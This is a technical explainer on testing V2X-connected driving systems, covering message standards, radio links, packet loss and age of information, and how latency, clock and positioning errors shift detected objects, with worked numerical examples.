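# Testing Cooperative Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Driving Systems

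## What a V2X-connected driving system is, and why it is harder to test than one vehicle

Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication is the wireless exchange of data between a vehicle and other vehicles (V2V), roadside infrastructure (V2I) or other road users. Many connected cars use the messages they receive only to warn the driver. A V2X-connected driving system combines the received data with data from the car's own cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range-finder), and brakes or steers based on the result.

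In a typical case, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. With half a second of reaction time and firm braking at 7 m/s², the car needs about 21 m to stop. Better sensors on the car would not help, because the van blocks their view until the pedestrian appears; on its own, the car could only have driven more slowly. But a roadside unit, a fixed station with a radio and often with sensors, stands across the street, and its camera can see behind the van. If the unit detects the pedestrian one second earlier, when the car is 13.9 m further back, and its message arrives promptly, the car has almost 26 m to stop. *V2X Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example, in which a boy chases a football near a parked food truck and other connected vehicles supply the missing view.

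The car under test, which receives and uses the data, is the ego vehicle. The roadside unit and any other vehicles that send it data are cooperating agents, and detecting objects from their combined data is cooperative perception. The roadside unit finds the pedestrian in a camera image, works out a position on the map, packs it into a message and transmits it. The car decodes the message, converts the position into its own coordinates, allows for the time that has passed and merges the report with its own detections. The planning software then decides whether to brake. An error at any step can cause the car to put the pedestrian in the wrong place or miss them entirely.

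### What the agents send

The simplest message is a status report, in which a vehicle broadcasts its position, speed and heading to every receiver in range, up to ten times a second. Status reports don't reveal the pedestrian behind the van, who carries no transmitter. To report the pedestrian, the roadside unit has to send a list of the objects its sensors have detected, with a position, speed and confidence level for each.

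A vehicle can broadcast the path it intends to follow. Neighbouring vehicles can use this data to forecast how it will move, which Huang and colleagues call cooperative prediction. A vehicle can also ask others to leave a gap so that it can merge. Unlike a broadcast, this request needs a reply, so losing the reply can do as much harm as losing the request.

The standards institute ETSI defines these messages in Europe, and the engineering society SAE International defines them in the United States. The two sets serve much the same purposes but use different formats.

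| Content | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's own position, speed and heading | Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM) | Basic Safety Message (BSM) |
| Warning of an event, such as hard braking | Decentralized Environmental Notification Message (DENM) | Event data in the BSM |
| Objects that the sender has detected | Collective Perception Message (CPM) | Sensor Data Sharing Message (SDSM) |
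| Intended manoeuvres and requests | Manoeuvre Coordination Message (MCM) | Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Message (MSCM) |
| Status of a pedestrian or cyclist with a device | VRU Awareness Message (VAM; VRU means vulnerable road user) | Personal Safety Message (PSM) |

### Two families of radio

Two types of direct radio carry these messages, mostly in the 5.9 GHz band. The older one uses IEEE 802.11p, a 2010 standard derived from Wi-Fi. It is called dedicated short-range communications (DSRC) in the United States and ITS-G5 in Europe. The newer one is cellular V2X (C-V2X), which the mobile-telephony standards body 3GPP based first on 4G (LTE-V2X) and later on 5G (5G-V2X). C-V2X has a direct mode in which vehicles transmit to each other without a base station.

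A Wi-Fi-based radio such as ITS-G5 waits until the channel is silent before transmitting, while an LTE-V2X radio working without a base station reserves time slots that repeat at regular intervals. Neither can decode the other's signals, and an EU spectrum decision in the Official Journal of the European Union calls them "two competing technologies". Both can carry the same CAM, but a delay measured over ITS-G5 may not hold over LTE-V2X.

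### Combining the data

Fusion means merging received data with the car's own, and engineers distinguish three kinds by what the agents share. In early fusion they share raw sensor data, such as lidar point clouds. This gives the receiver the most information but uses a lot of bandwidth. In late fusion each agent runs its own detector and sends only the resulting object list. The list is short, but any noise or gap in it carries over into the merged result. A CPM carries such a list, so the roadside unit opposite the van would normally support late fusion. In intermediate fusion the agents send compressed features, the arrays of numbers that a neural network computes on the way from sensor data to detections. Huang and colleagues regard this as a workable compromise between accuracy and bandwidth, but it requires the ego vehicle's network to process features from the sender's network, which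 another company may have trained. All three kinds also require alignment, in which the receiver converts the data to a common time and coordinate frame before combining them.

### Scores and kinds of test

To score detections, testers first need a rule for when a predicted box matches a real object. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a car's true box, viewed from above, measures 4 m by 2 m. A predicted box of the same size that is 1 m too far forward overlaps it by 6 m², and the two boxes cover 10 m² in total, so the IoU is 0.6. If the predicted box is instead 1 m too far to the side, the overlap is 4 m² and the total is 12 m², so the IoU is 0.33. At the common threshold of 0.5, only the first prediction counts as a match. A pedestrian's box is usually less than 1 m wide, so a sideways error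 of 1 m leaves no overlap.

Average precision (AP) summarises a detector's performance over many objects. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. If a scene contains ten objects and the detector reports eight boxes, six of them right, precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.6. Each box comes with a confidence value. Lowering the confidence cut-off normally raises recall and lowers precision, and AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. It runs from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 100), and AP@0.5 means AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. AP gives every object of a class the same weight, so the pedestrian behind the van counts the same as someone standing well away from the road. A detector's AP can therefore rise while it still misses the person in the car's path.

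Researchers usually compute AP in open-loop tests, which run the system on recorded data. If the system commands the car to brake, the recording continues unchanged. In a closed-loop test, on a track or in a simulator, the system's driving changes what happens next. When the car slows, its angle of view past the van changes, and so does the path of the radio signal from the roadside unit. Open-loop tests are cheap and exactly repeatable, which makes them good for finding detection errors, but testers need closed-loop tests to learn whether those errors lead to collisions.

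### Where V2X is in use in late 2026

China has gone furthest in deploying C-V2X. It had more than 11,000 roadside units by early 2026, according to *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* (范, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. But in the first half of 2026, carmakers delivered only 344,000 passenger cars with factory-fitted C-V2X, or 4.03% of the market. *China C-V2X* (2026), a note from the analyst firm TechInsights, reports fewer than 30 mass-production models with the radio and forecasts a market share of about 25% by 2030 if government mandates follow.

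One such mandate, now in draft, would require all new commercial buses, lorries and articulated lorries to leave the factory with an LTE-V2X terminal, starting 25 months after it takes effect, 范 reports. The 2027 edition of C-NCAP, China's new-car safety rating, tightens its three existing C-V2X test cases and adds three more; the set includes a crossing vehicle behind an obstruction. Most of these functions still do not apply the brakes. Li Keqiang, chief scientist of China's national centre for intelligent connected vehicles, said in October 2026 that services would reach cars that year through dashboard apps and displays, and should be integrated with automated driving systems in 2027.

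In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has reserved the 30 MHz from 5.895 to 5.925 GHz for transport systems and chosen C-V2X as the only technology for them. Under the FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025), operators may run DSRC roadside units only until 14 December 2026. The notice lists 124 active licensees and describes two decades of DSRC deployment as "extremely sparse". Atlanta now has a "Day One Deployment District" for C-V2X. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of 5GAA, the industry association that promotes C-V2X, presents the district as evidence that large-scale use is feasible. It also reports a demonstration, in real traffic in Paris, of 5G-V2X for protecting pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

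The European Union still lacks common binding specifications for cooperative services. The Commission adopted a regulation in 2019, but it never took effect because Parliament and the Council objected. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) schedules a supporting study for a new attempt in 2026. The C-Roads platform and an industry group, the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, have published a common communication profile that covers ITS-G5 first. A draft decision of June 2026 would open 20 MHz channels alongside the present 10 MHz ones, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation.

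India has the broadest plan. A draft rule of August 2026 would require V2V radio in all new vehicles from October 2028 (Business Today, *India's next road safety upgrade*, 2026). It would cover vehicle categories L, M and N, which include two-wheelers, cars and lorries (IANS, *Centre proposes smart safety system for vehicles to prevent collisions*, 2026). From October 2027, any vehicle that already has such a radio would have to meet the Indian standard AIS-230.

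A carmaker that sells in all these markets therefore has to test more than one radio and more than one message set. It also has to test how its system handles traffic in which most vehicles send no messages. China's 4% is a share of new cars only, and the share among all cars on the road is lower. Even if 4% of all cars had the radio, two cars that met by chance could exchange messages in only one of 625 encounters (0.04 × 0.04).

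### Why the connected system is harder to test

In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 researchers and practitioners who work on testing automated driving and identified seven unmet needs, one of which concerns V2X. They argue that a cooperative system must be validated both as individual vehicles and as a group, and that existing test frameworks mainly cover the single vehicle. Since 59% of the respondents work at research institutes, the survey is better evidence of what testers feel they lack than of how carmakers test.

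Testing is harder partly because no single company controls the whole system. A carmaker can freeze the software in its own test car, but not the detector in a city's roadside unit or the software in other brands' cars. According to 范, the Chinese carmaker NIO announced in early 2026 that it would deliver C-V2X functions to several new models by over-the-air update. Such an update can change what nearby cars of other brands receive, even though those cars haven't been modified, so test results from before the update may no longer hold. Faults are also harder to trace, because when a pedestrian's reported position is wrong, the carmaker has the message but usually not the camera image it was based on.

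The number of cooperating agents also changes during a drive. A car may have no partner for several kilometres, then a roadside unit and four vehicles at one junction, then none again. The fusion software has to work with each of these numbers and through the changes between them, for example when the roadside unit drops out of range while the pedestrian is still behind the van. A vehicle working alone has a fixed set of sensors, so its software may have to handle a failed sensor but not a new one during a drive.

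Radio conditions are partly random, and they depend on where the vehicles are. A lorry between two cars weakens the signal, and moving either car by a few metres may restore it. The same test can therefore pass on one run and fail on the next with identical software. If a particular sequence of lost messages causes a collision in one run out of 100, the chance of missing it in ten runs is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so ten clean runs are weak evidence that the fault is absent. To have a 95% chance of seeing the collision at least once, the tester needs 299 runs.

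A single cause can also affect several vehicles together. If a passing lorry knocks the roadside camera out of alignment, every car in range receives the same wrong position for a pedestrian, and several may brake unnecessarily. Tests of one car at a time would record minor false alarms and miss the pile-up that can follow when one car brakes and the car behind it does not.

Connected driving also makes it harder to define the test oracle, the rule that decides whether a test passes. For a car that relies on its own sensors, a workable oracle might be that it must avoid any pedestrian who was in view early enough. For the connected car, hitting a pedestrian can be a failure or an unavoidable accident, depending on whether the message arrived, how old it was and how accurate it was. It is just as hard to judge the car's response when the roadside unit reports a pedestrian that the car's own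 sensors cannot check for because the van blocks their view. Hard braking is right if the report is true and dangerous to the traffic behind if it is false. Engineers may reasonably disagree about how much the car should slow down based on one report from someone else's camera.

### Counting the conditions

A short calculation gives an idea of the scale. In one driving scene, such as the van and the pedestrian, three quantities can describe each cooperating agent. Latency is the time from a sensor measurement at the sender to its use at the receiver. Packet loss is the failure of a transmitted message to arrive in usable form. Pose error is an error in an agent's estimated position or heading, which displaces everything the agent reports. Each quantity can have five levels, for instance latencies of 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400 milliseconds.

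With one agent there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 cases. With two there are 125² = 15,625, and with three there are 125³ = 1,953,125. If a simulator takes 20 seconds for each case, running the three-agent version of this one scene on a single machine takes 452 days. Repeating runs to allow for chance, changing the weather or moving the van would add to that time.

The count is rough. It includes duplicates, because latency and pose error no longer matter for an agent that loses all its messages. If total loss is one of the five loss levels, the 125 cases for one agent shrink to 101, and the total for three agents falls to 1,030,301. The count also assumes that each quantity stays constant throughout the scene. On the road, latency and loss vary from one message to the next, which adds far more cases than the duplicates account for. Testers therefore have to pick a small part of the grid. A report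 of no collisions in 10,000 three-agent cases would cover about half of one per cent of the full grid, and its value would depend on how testers chose the cases.

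## How V2X messages are delayed or lost

In the van example, a roadside unit's camera sees the pedestrian before the car can. The message then has to get through the unit's software, wait for a turn on the radio channel, cross the street as a radio signal and pass an error check in the car. Each step takes time, and the message can be lost at several of them.

### Before the radio transmits

The first delay occurs before any message exists, while the unit's software detects the pedestrian and estimates their speed. *VALISENS* (Wan, Keen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at a public junction in Dresden. Each type of sensor produces its own object list, and a fusion program merges the lists before the unit builds a Collective Perception Message. The merged list may then have to wait for the next message to be sent. If the unit sends ten messages a second and detections finish at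 times unrelated to the sending schedule, a detection waits 50 ms on average and 100 ms at worst.

Encoding and signing the message takes much less time. *Experimental Characterization of Delay and Age of Information in DSRC V2V* (Jiménez-Soria, Soret and Aguayo-Torres, 2022) measured delays on an IEEE 802.11p link built from open-source software and low-cost radios. The upper layers, which encode and secure the message, added 0.5 ms. The lower layers took 0.8 ms in the transmitter and 0.5 ms in the receiver.

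An 802.11p radio then transmits the message at once if the channel stays idle for a short fixed time. If the channel is busy, the radio first counts down a random waiting time. The sender never repeats a message, and it can't detect who received it because receivers send no acknowledgement. The radio drops a message that is still waiting when its channel interval ends, because a newer one will soon replace it.

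LTE-V2X radios that work without a base station choose their reserved slots by semi-persistent scheduling. According to *Adaptive Semi-Persistent Scheduling for Enhanced On-road Safety in Decentralized V2X Networks* (2021), each vehicle measures the signal strength in every slot over the last 1,000 subframes (one second). It then picks a slot that its neighbours seem unlikely to use and keeps it for a series of messages. *A fixed-point model for semi-persistent scheduling of vehicular safety messages* (2018) treats the wait for that slot as uniformly random between zero and the message period, which adds an average delay of 50 ms at ten messages a second.

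### Received power and interference

A V2X signal takes about 1 µs to travel 300 m, according to *On the evaluation of the impact of jamming attacks* (Malik, 2026). Transmitting all the bits takes longer. A 400-byte message sent at 3 Mbit/s occupies the channel for just over 1 ms.

The signal weakens on the way, and engineers add up the gains and losses in decibels:

P_r = P_t + G_t + G_r − ΣL

P_t and P_r are the transmitted and received power in dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt), G_t and G_r are the antenna gains, and ΣL is the sum of all losses. In empty space the loss is 20 log₁₀(4πd/λ), where d is the distance and λ is the wavelength, about 5.1 cm at 5.9 GHz. This is 88 dB at 100 m, so a signal sent at 20 dBm through antennas without gain arrives at −68 dBm. Each doubling of the distance adds another 6 dB of loss. Veins, a widely used simulator of vehicle radio, ignores signals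 below −95 dBm by default, and on these assumptions the signal would fall to that level only after 2.3 km.

Whether the receiver can read the signal depends on what else reaches its antenna. The measure is the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR):

SINR = signal power / (interference power + noise power)

The SINR is calculated with powers in milliwatts. If the roadside unit's signal arrives at −80 dBm and the noise is −98 dBm, the SINR without interference is 63, or 18 dB. If a hidden vehicle transmits at the same moment and its signal arrives at −83 dBm, the SINR drops to about 2, or 3 dB, even though the roadside unit's signal is unchanged.

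### Bit errors and the error check

The receiver makes some errors when it converts the signal back into bits, and it makes more as the SINR falls. To compensate, the transmitter adds redundant bits, one for every data bit at the common code rate of 1/2. It also spreads neighbouring bits across different frequencies so that a brief disturbance does not destroy them all. The decoder can then correct a limited number of errors.

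After decoding, the receiver computes a checksum, the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), and compares it with the one in the packet. If they differ, it discards the whole packet, because the CRC does not identify which bits are wrong. If the packet lists detected objects, a single wrong bit in the entry for a parked car also removes the entry for a pedestrian. If bit errors are independent and b is the bit error rate that remains after decoding, the packet error rate for a packet of n bits is 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ. At one wrong bit in 10,000, a 200-byte packet fails 15% of the time and a 400-byte packet 27%.

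Long packets are also vulnerable because the receiver estimates the channel's distortion mainly from a known pattern at the start of the packet. In fast-changing traffic, that estimate can be out of date before the packet ends. Nagalapur, Brännström and Ström (2015), in *On Channel Estimation for 802.11p in Highly Time-Varying Vehicular Channels*, attribute most of the high error rate of off-the-shelf 802.11p chips to outdated estimates. Object lists are usually longer than status reports, so a link that carries status reports reliably may still lose object lists.

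*Prediction-Aided V2X Safety Message Recovery via Uncertainty-Aware LDPC Decoding* (2026) proposes a way to recover some packets that fail the CRC. The receiver forecasts the sender's state from its earlier messages, turns the forecast into a probability for each bit and decodes the packet again. The method needs no retransmission, but it depends on recent messages having arrived, and there are none for a newly detected pedestrian.

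### Obstacles, reflections and channel models

When a lorry blocks the direct path between the roadside unit and the car, the signal reaches the car only by bending around the lorry or reflecting off buildings and other vehicles. The reflections travel different distances, so they reinforce each other in one place and cancel a few centimetres away. This rapid variation in signal strength is called fading. Simulators estimate received power with channel models, which differ in how fully they represent these effects.

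| Model | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Free space | Distance and wavelength | The road, obstacles and all reflections |
| Two-ray | The direct path and one reflection from the road | Buildings, other vehicles and blocked paths |
| Obstacle shadowing | Extra loss when an object cuts the direct path | Reflections that get round the object, and fading |
| Statistical fading | Random variation from many reflections | Where the objects are, and usually how the statistics change as vehicles move |
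| Geometry-based stochastic | Separate paths from reflectors placed on a map | Objects missing from the map; it also needs measurements to set its parameters |

Even one reflection off the road can weaken a signal. When both antennas are 1.6 m above the road, the reflected path is one wavelength longer than the direct path at a distance of about 100 m. Reflection at such a shallow angle roughly reverses the wave, so the two signals largely cancel. The two-ray model therefore predicts a sharp dip in signal strength at that distance, which the free-space model does not. Malik used the free-space model for vehicles driving close together on a highway with no buildings or oncoming traffic. It is a reasonable first approximation in that setting, but a poor one for a city junction.

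*Communication Technologies for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Rizkalla and Kliks, 2025) includes measurements by Ibrahim Rashdan of the link between a car and a cyclist in Germering, near Munich. They were made in October 2018 at 5.2 GHz, on a street where parked cars repeatedly blocked the direct path. The direct path carried about 42 times as much power as the reflections when it was clear, but only about 3.4 times as much behind the parked cars. The parked cars reduced signal strength by at most 5 dB, so a model based only on received power would show the link as nearly unaffected.

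In simulations using the standard urban models that ETSI has adopted, packet errors disappeared as the signal got stronger. On this measured channel, they levelled off at a floor that no increase in signal strength removed. Rashdan suggests that better receivers and channel estimation may lower this floor. A tester who uses one of the simpler models could therefore wrongly conclude that a stronger transmitter would prevent these losses.

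### A busy channel

Messages can also be lost at short range, where the signal is strong, because too many vehicles are transmitting. *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication* (2026) simulated vehicles sending signed messages to a roadside unit. On a congested channel with a clear line of sight, about 85% of short-range messages arrived when signed with ECDSA, the current method, compared with about 62% when signed with Falcon, which uses longer signatures designed to resist quantum computers. With the line of sight blocked, the choice of signature made almost no difference, because weak signals caused most of the losses.

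If two LTE-V2X vehicles reserve the same slot, their messages collide every time until one of them chooses a new slot. The two vehicles also cannot receive each other's messages, because a radio cannot receive while it transmits. At ten messages a second, the standard has each reservation last a random 5 to 15 messages, so a collision can last a second or more. *Improving One-Shot Transmission in NR Sidelink Resource Allocation for V2X Communication* (2023) calls the result a wireless blind spot and limits how long it lasts by having vehicles occasionally send a message outside their reserved slot.

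Vehicles send less when the channel fills up, to keep it usable. They measure the channel busy ratio, the share of the channel on which the sensed power exceeds a threshold. *Exploiting Repetitions and Interference Cancellation for the 6G-V2X Sidelink Autonomous Mode* (2026) uses a threshold of −94 dBm and windows of 100 ms. ETSI's rules for ITS-G5 lengthen the interval between messages as this ratio rises, in their simplest version from 100 ms on a quiet channel to one second on a crowded one. In the United States, SAE's J2945/1 lengthens the interval between Basic Safety Messages to up to 600 ms as the number of nearby vehicles grows. A track test with one car and one roadside unit never triggers these rules, so the message rate it measures is a best case.

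### Why an average loss rate is not enough

Requirements for V2X links often combine a maximum delay with a maximum loss rate. *Enhancing 5G V2X Mode 2 for Sporadic Traffic* (2025), for example, uses a delay limit of 10 ms, with a loss limit of 10% for low levels of automation and 0.1% for high levels. But two links with the same 10% loss rate can behave very differently.

A sender that transmits ten messages a second sends 36,000 an hour, and at 10% loss the car misses 3,600 of them. If losses are independent, the probability that one message arrives and the next five are lost is 0.9 × 0.1⁵ = 0.000009. The car would therefore miss five or more messages in a row about 0.32 times an hour, or once every three hours.

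The Gilbert-Elliott model describes a channel that switches between a good state and a bad one. In its simplest form, every message arrives in the good state and none in the bad state. If bad spells last five messages on average, the channel has a 1 in 5 chance of recovering after each lost message. The 3,600 messages lost each hour then fall into 3,600 / 5 = 720 bad spells. A spell lasts at least five messages if the channel stays bad after each of the first four, which has a probability of 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. This gives 720 × 0.41 ≈ 295 spells of five or more lost messages an hour, or one every 12 seconds on average.

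The car in the van example had about 5 m to spare, which it covers in 0.37 seconds. Ignoring other delays, it could still stop in time after missing the first three reports of the pedestrian, but not after missing the first four. If losses are independent, the chance of missing four in a row is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. On the two-state channel, it is 0.1 × 0.8³, or about 1 in 20.

The average gap between received messages, one of the standard measures in *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* (2026), does not distinguish the two channels either, because it is 111 ms on both. Testers need a measure that is sensitive to long gaps, such as the probability that two vehicles receive nothing from each other within a set time.

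### The age of the latest information

Latency also hides these gaps, because a message that never arrives has no latency. The age of information does show them. At time t it is

Δ(t) = t − U(t)

where U(t) is the time at which the sender generated the newest message received so far. The age grows steadily until a newer message arrives, then drops to that message's latency, so a plot of it looks like a saw blade. Suppose that every message that arrives takes 20 ms and that five in a row are lost. The recorded latency is still 20 ms, but the age reaches 620 ms before the next message arrives. This suits safety testing better, since the car has to act on the newest information it holds, however quickly that information once travelled. For a roadside unit's object list, testers should count the age from the camera image, or they will leave out the time that detection took.

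If latency is constant, the average age is the latency plus E[Y²] / (2E[Y]), where Y is the gap between the generation times of successive received messages and E means the average. Squaring gives long gaps extra weight. The two channels then compare as follows, with latency left out:

| At 10 messages a second and 10% loss | Independent losses | Two-state channel |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between received messages | 111 ms | 111 ms |
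| Runs of five or more misses per hour | 0.3 | 295 |
| Average age | 61 ms | 100 ms |
| Time per hour with age above 500 ms | 0.04 s | 147 s |

The average age still understates the difference, so testers should record the peak ages too. *Mode 0* (2026) simulated semi-persistent scheduling against a proposed alternative. At the critical load, the average ages were close, at 1.20 and 1.07 message periods, but the mean of the longest gaps was about 841 ms with semi-persistent scheduling and 385 ms with the alternative. The alternative did not keep this advantage in further simulated conditions, so the comparison does not show which scheme is better.

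Sending messages more often has limited benefit. Jiménez-Soria and colleagues replayed simulated highway traffic through radios connected by cable. When vehicles sent 400-byte messages every 100 ms, one in ten pairs of vehicles up to 500 m apart had an average peak age above roughly 500 ms. With 800-byte messages every 10 ms, this threshold fell to about 300 ms. Sending ten times as many messages, each twice as long, cut the age by less than half because many more of them collided or never left the sender.

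Age of information is a limited safety measure because it treats all senders alike. *Focusing on Information Context for ITS using a Spatial Age of Information* (Heinovski, Torres Gómez and Dressler, 2023) weights age by the sender's position, because a vehicle approaching the same junction matters more than one driving away. A test of the van scene should likewise report the age of the pedestrian's entry, since an average over all senders could be low even when that entry is stale.

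### What trials have measured

Measured delays on direct radio links range from a few to about 25 ms. *Latency Components in 5G for Edge Application Discovery and Proximity Services* (2026) cites link measurements that averaged about 25 ms for C-V2X and 10 ms for ITS-G5, compared with standard targets of 3 to 10 ms for direct cellular links. Jiménez-Soria and colleagues found a median delay of about 4 ms on cabled 802.11p radios in their highway scenario, with a message every 10 ms. The results depend on the radio mode, the software and the points at which engineers start and stop timing. None of these figures includes the time the sender needs to detect an object.

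Messages that travel through a 5G network take a longer route. *Direct-V2X Support with 5G Network-based Communications* (2026) models the delay as the sum of five parts: the radio link, the transport network, the core network, the internet connection to a server and the server's processing. It also finds that sending a separate copy to every vehicle does not scale to dense traffic, so the network has to broadcast each message.

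Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CICV5G*, measured the round-trip delay between vehicle and cloud server at Tongji University's test site, collecting more than 300,000 records. In the urban and main-road zones, where coverage was good, the delay averaged about 18 ms and nine in ten messages took no more than 25 ms. The slowest took 694 ms, or almost seven message periods at ten messages a second. Driving speed between 0 and 80 km/h made little difference. Message rate had a larger effect, with the average delay rising from about 18.7 ms at 10 to 33 messages a second to 28 ms at 100.

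Coverage had the largest effect. With a weak signal, the share of long delays was up to 180 times as high as with a strong one. The connection sometimes dropped in the rural zone, so Zhang and colleagues reported no average for it, only the minimum and the share of delays above 100 ms. Their system used TCP, a protocol that resends lost data, so a lost packet shows up as a late one. A test of direct radio, which does not resend, would record the same event as a loss. Comparing the two by latency alone therefore favours direct radio.

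### Predicting losses from the channel

A drive past a roadside unit yields too few messages to measure the loss rate at each point. At 50 km/h in a city, the statistics of the radio channel stay constant for less than 100 ms, about the usual interval between messages. In *Frame Error Rate Prediction for Non-Stationary Wireless Vehicular Communication Links*, Dakić, Rainer and colleagues (2023) instead held each set of modelled channel conditions constant in a laboratory emulator while sending 20,000 frames (radio packets) between real 802.11p modems. They trained a neural network to predict the frame error rate from the channel's frequency response.

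The network sorts links into four classes by error rate: up to 0.05%, 0.05% to 10%, 10% to 50%, and above 50%. It chose the right class for 85% of the modelled test samples and for 78% of the measurements from a drive in Vienna, which were not used in training. Most mistakes on the Vienna measurements involved the two middle classes. Most of the modelled samples fell into the best or the worst class, which is consistent with a link that either works or fails. Rizkalla and Kliks report that a later network reached 90% on modelled links between vehicles and roadside units, and that a version extended to links between vehicles reached 82% on both types together.

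A car could use such a prediction to judge whether a roadside unit is silent because the street is empty or because the link is broken. The classes are coarse for setting the loss rate in a test. The second one ranges from one lost message in 2,000 to one in ten, and the class alone is not enough to tell whether messages are lost one at a time or several in a row.

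## How old or misplaced data shift objects

A message can arrive intact and still give the wrong position for the pedestrian behind the van. The roadside unit measures the pedestrian's position relative to its own camera when it takes the image, and this must be converted to the pedestrian's current position relative to the car. The conversion uses the position, heading and clock of both agents, and an error in any of these shifts every object in the message.

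### Converting a position

Suppose the sender reports an object x metres in front of it and y metres to its left. The sender's own place on the map is (X_S, Y_S), and it faces in direction θ_S, measured anticlockwise from east. The object's map position (X, Y) is then

X = X_S + x cos θ_S − y sin θ_S

Y = Y_S + x sin θ_S + y cos θ_S

The ego vehicle, at (X_E, Y_E) with heading θ_E, subtracts its own position and rotates the result into its own frame:

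x′ = (X − X_E) cos θ_E + (Y − Y_E) sin θ_E

y′ = −(X − X_E) sin θ_E + (Y − Y_E) cos θ_E

Suppose a roadside unit is at (108, 230) with its camera facing west, and a car is at (100, 200) driving north. The camera detects a pedestrian 6 m ahead of it and 4 m to its left. This puts the pedestrian at (102, 226) on the map, which is 26 m ahead of the car and 2 m to its right.

Engineers write the two steps as one matrix product, p_E = T_E⁻¹ T_S p_S, where T turns an agent's local coordinates into map coordinates and T⁻¹ does the reverse. *Robust Collaborative 3D Object Detection in Presence of Pose Errors* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses this order. *Vehicle-to-Everything Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Driving*, a later version of the 2023 survey by Huang, Liu and colleagues, extends T to three dimensions but mistakenly swaps the subscripts, giving T_S⁻¹ T_E. In the example, that formula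 would put the pedestrian 12 m ahead and 24 m to the left. A test with one object at a known position is enough to catch such a mistake.

Timing matters because T_S has to be the sender's pose when it took the image, and T_E has to be the car's current pose. If the image is 100 ms old and a car travelling at 50 km/h uses its own pose from the time of the image, everything in the message appears 1.4 m too far ahead, including the parked van. Even with both poses right, the conversion doesn't account for any movement of the object since the image was taken.

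### How large a shift ruins a detection

Take a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, and shift its predicted box lengthwise by d. The overlap is 1.8 × (4.5 − d), and the two boxes together cover 1.8 × (4.5 + d), so

IoU = (4.5 − d) / (4.5 + d)

Shifting a bounding box 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide by 1.5 m lengthwise lowers its intersection over union (IoU) with the original box to 0.5. A car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) moves that far in 100 ms. A sideways shift of 0.6 m also lowers the IoU to 0.5. An error in the sender's heading shifts an object across the sender's line of sight by the object's distance times the tangent of the error. At 50 m, an error of about 0.7 degrees shifts the object 0.6 m.

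| IoU threshold | Lengthwise shift | Delay at 15 m/s | Sideways shift | Heading error at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.42 m | 162 ms | 0.97 m | 1.1° |
| 0.5 | 1.50 m | 100 ms | 0.60 m | 0.7° |
| 0.7 | 0.79 m | 53 ms | 0.32 m | 0.4° |

Small lengthwise and sideways errors add up. A lengthwise shift of 0.8 m alone reduces IoU to 0.70, and a sideways shift of 0.3 m alone reduces it to 0.71, but together they reduce it to 0.52.

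Delay shifts a car's box along its direction of travel, where the box is long, so IoU falls less than it would for an equal sideways shift. A heading error affects cars driving towards or away from the sender most, because it shifts their boxes sideways. For a pedestrian 0.5 m wide, a sideways shift of 17 cm halves the IoU. Such a shift hardly matters for the decision to brake, so AP at a threshold of 0.5 is a harsh measure for pedestrians. *GeoScaffold* (2026) illustrates this with fusion networks trained and validated on real recordings from two intersections in the UrbanIng-V2X dataset. With no added error, the widely used fusion network V2X-ViT reached an AP@0.5 of 0.63 for cars and 0.10 for pedestrians.

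### Clocks, sensors and satellites

Huang and colleagues report that both DSRC and C-V2X radios take their time from navigation satellites, and that C-V2X has the stricter timing requirement. If the sender's clock is still 50 ms ahead, it stamps each image 50 ms too late. The receiving car then treats the data as fresher than they are and corrects too little for movement, placing a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s 0.75 m behind its true position. The same offset distorts latency measurements during testing. If the true latency is 80 ms, subtracting the sender's timestamp from the receiver's gives 30 ms.

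Even with perfect clocks, sensors add a time difference. If the car and the roadside unit each take ten images a second without coordination, the newest image from the unit can be up to 100 ms older than the car's, and radio delay adds to this. A spinning lidar that turns ten times a second measures objects at the start of a sweep almost 100 ms before those at the end, though the whole sweep often has a single timestamp.

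Satellite positioning is the main source of pose error. *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports centimetre-level accuracy when the receiver uses correction signals, a method called real-time kinematic positioning. Between tall buildings, however, satellite signals may be blocked or may reflect off a wall before reaching the antenna. The reflected signal travels further, so the receiver overestimates its distance to that satellite and computes the wrong position. *Interpenetrating Cooperative Localization in Dynamic Connected Vehicle Networks* (2018) found raw satellite positions off by up to 9 m on average in the tracks of 24 vehicles from Safety Pilot, a US trial of connected cars.

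Neighbouring vehicles share part of this error, and the shared part cancels. If the same disturbance moves both the sender's and the car's position 3 m to the east, X − X_E doesn't change. Installers normally survey a roadside unit's position, so the unit doesn't share the car's error, and that error remains in full. Testers who add independent noise from the same distribution to every agent miss this difference between V2V and V2I.

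*Accurate Cooperative Sensor Fusion by Parameterized Covariance Generation* (2022) found that a vehicle's speed predicts its lengthwise and sideways positioning errors well, and fitted a curve to each. A vehicle could use such curves to tell receivers how far to trust its reported position.

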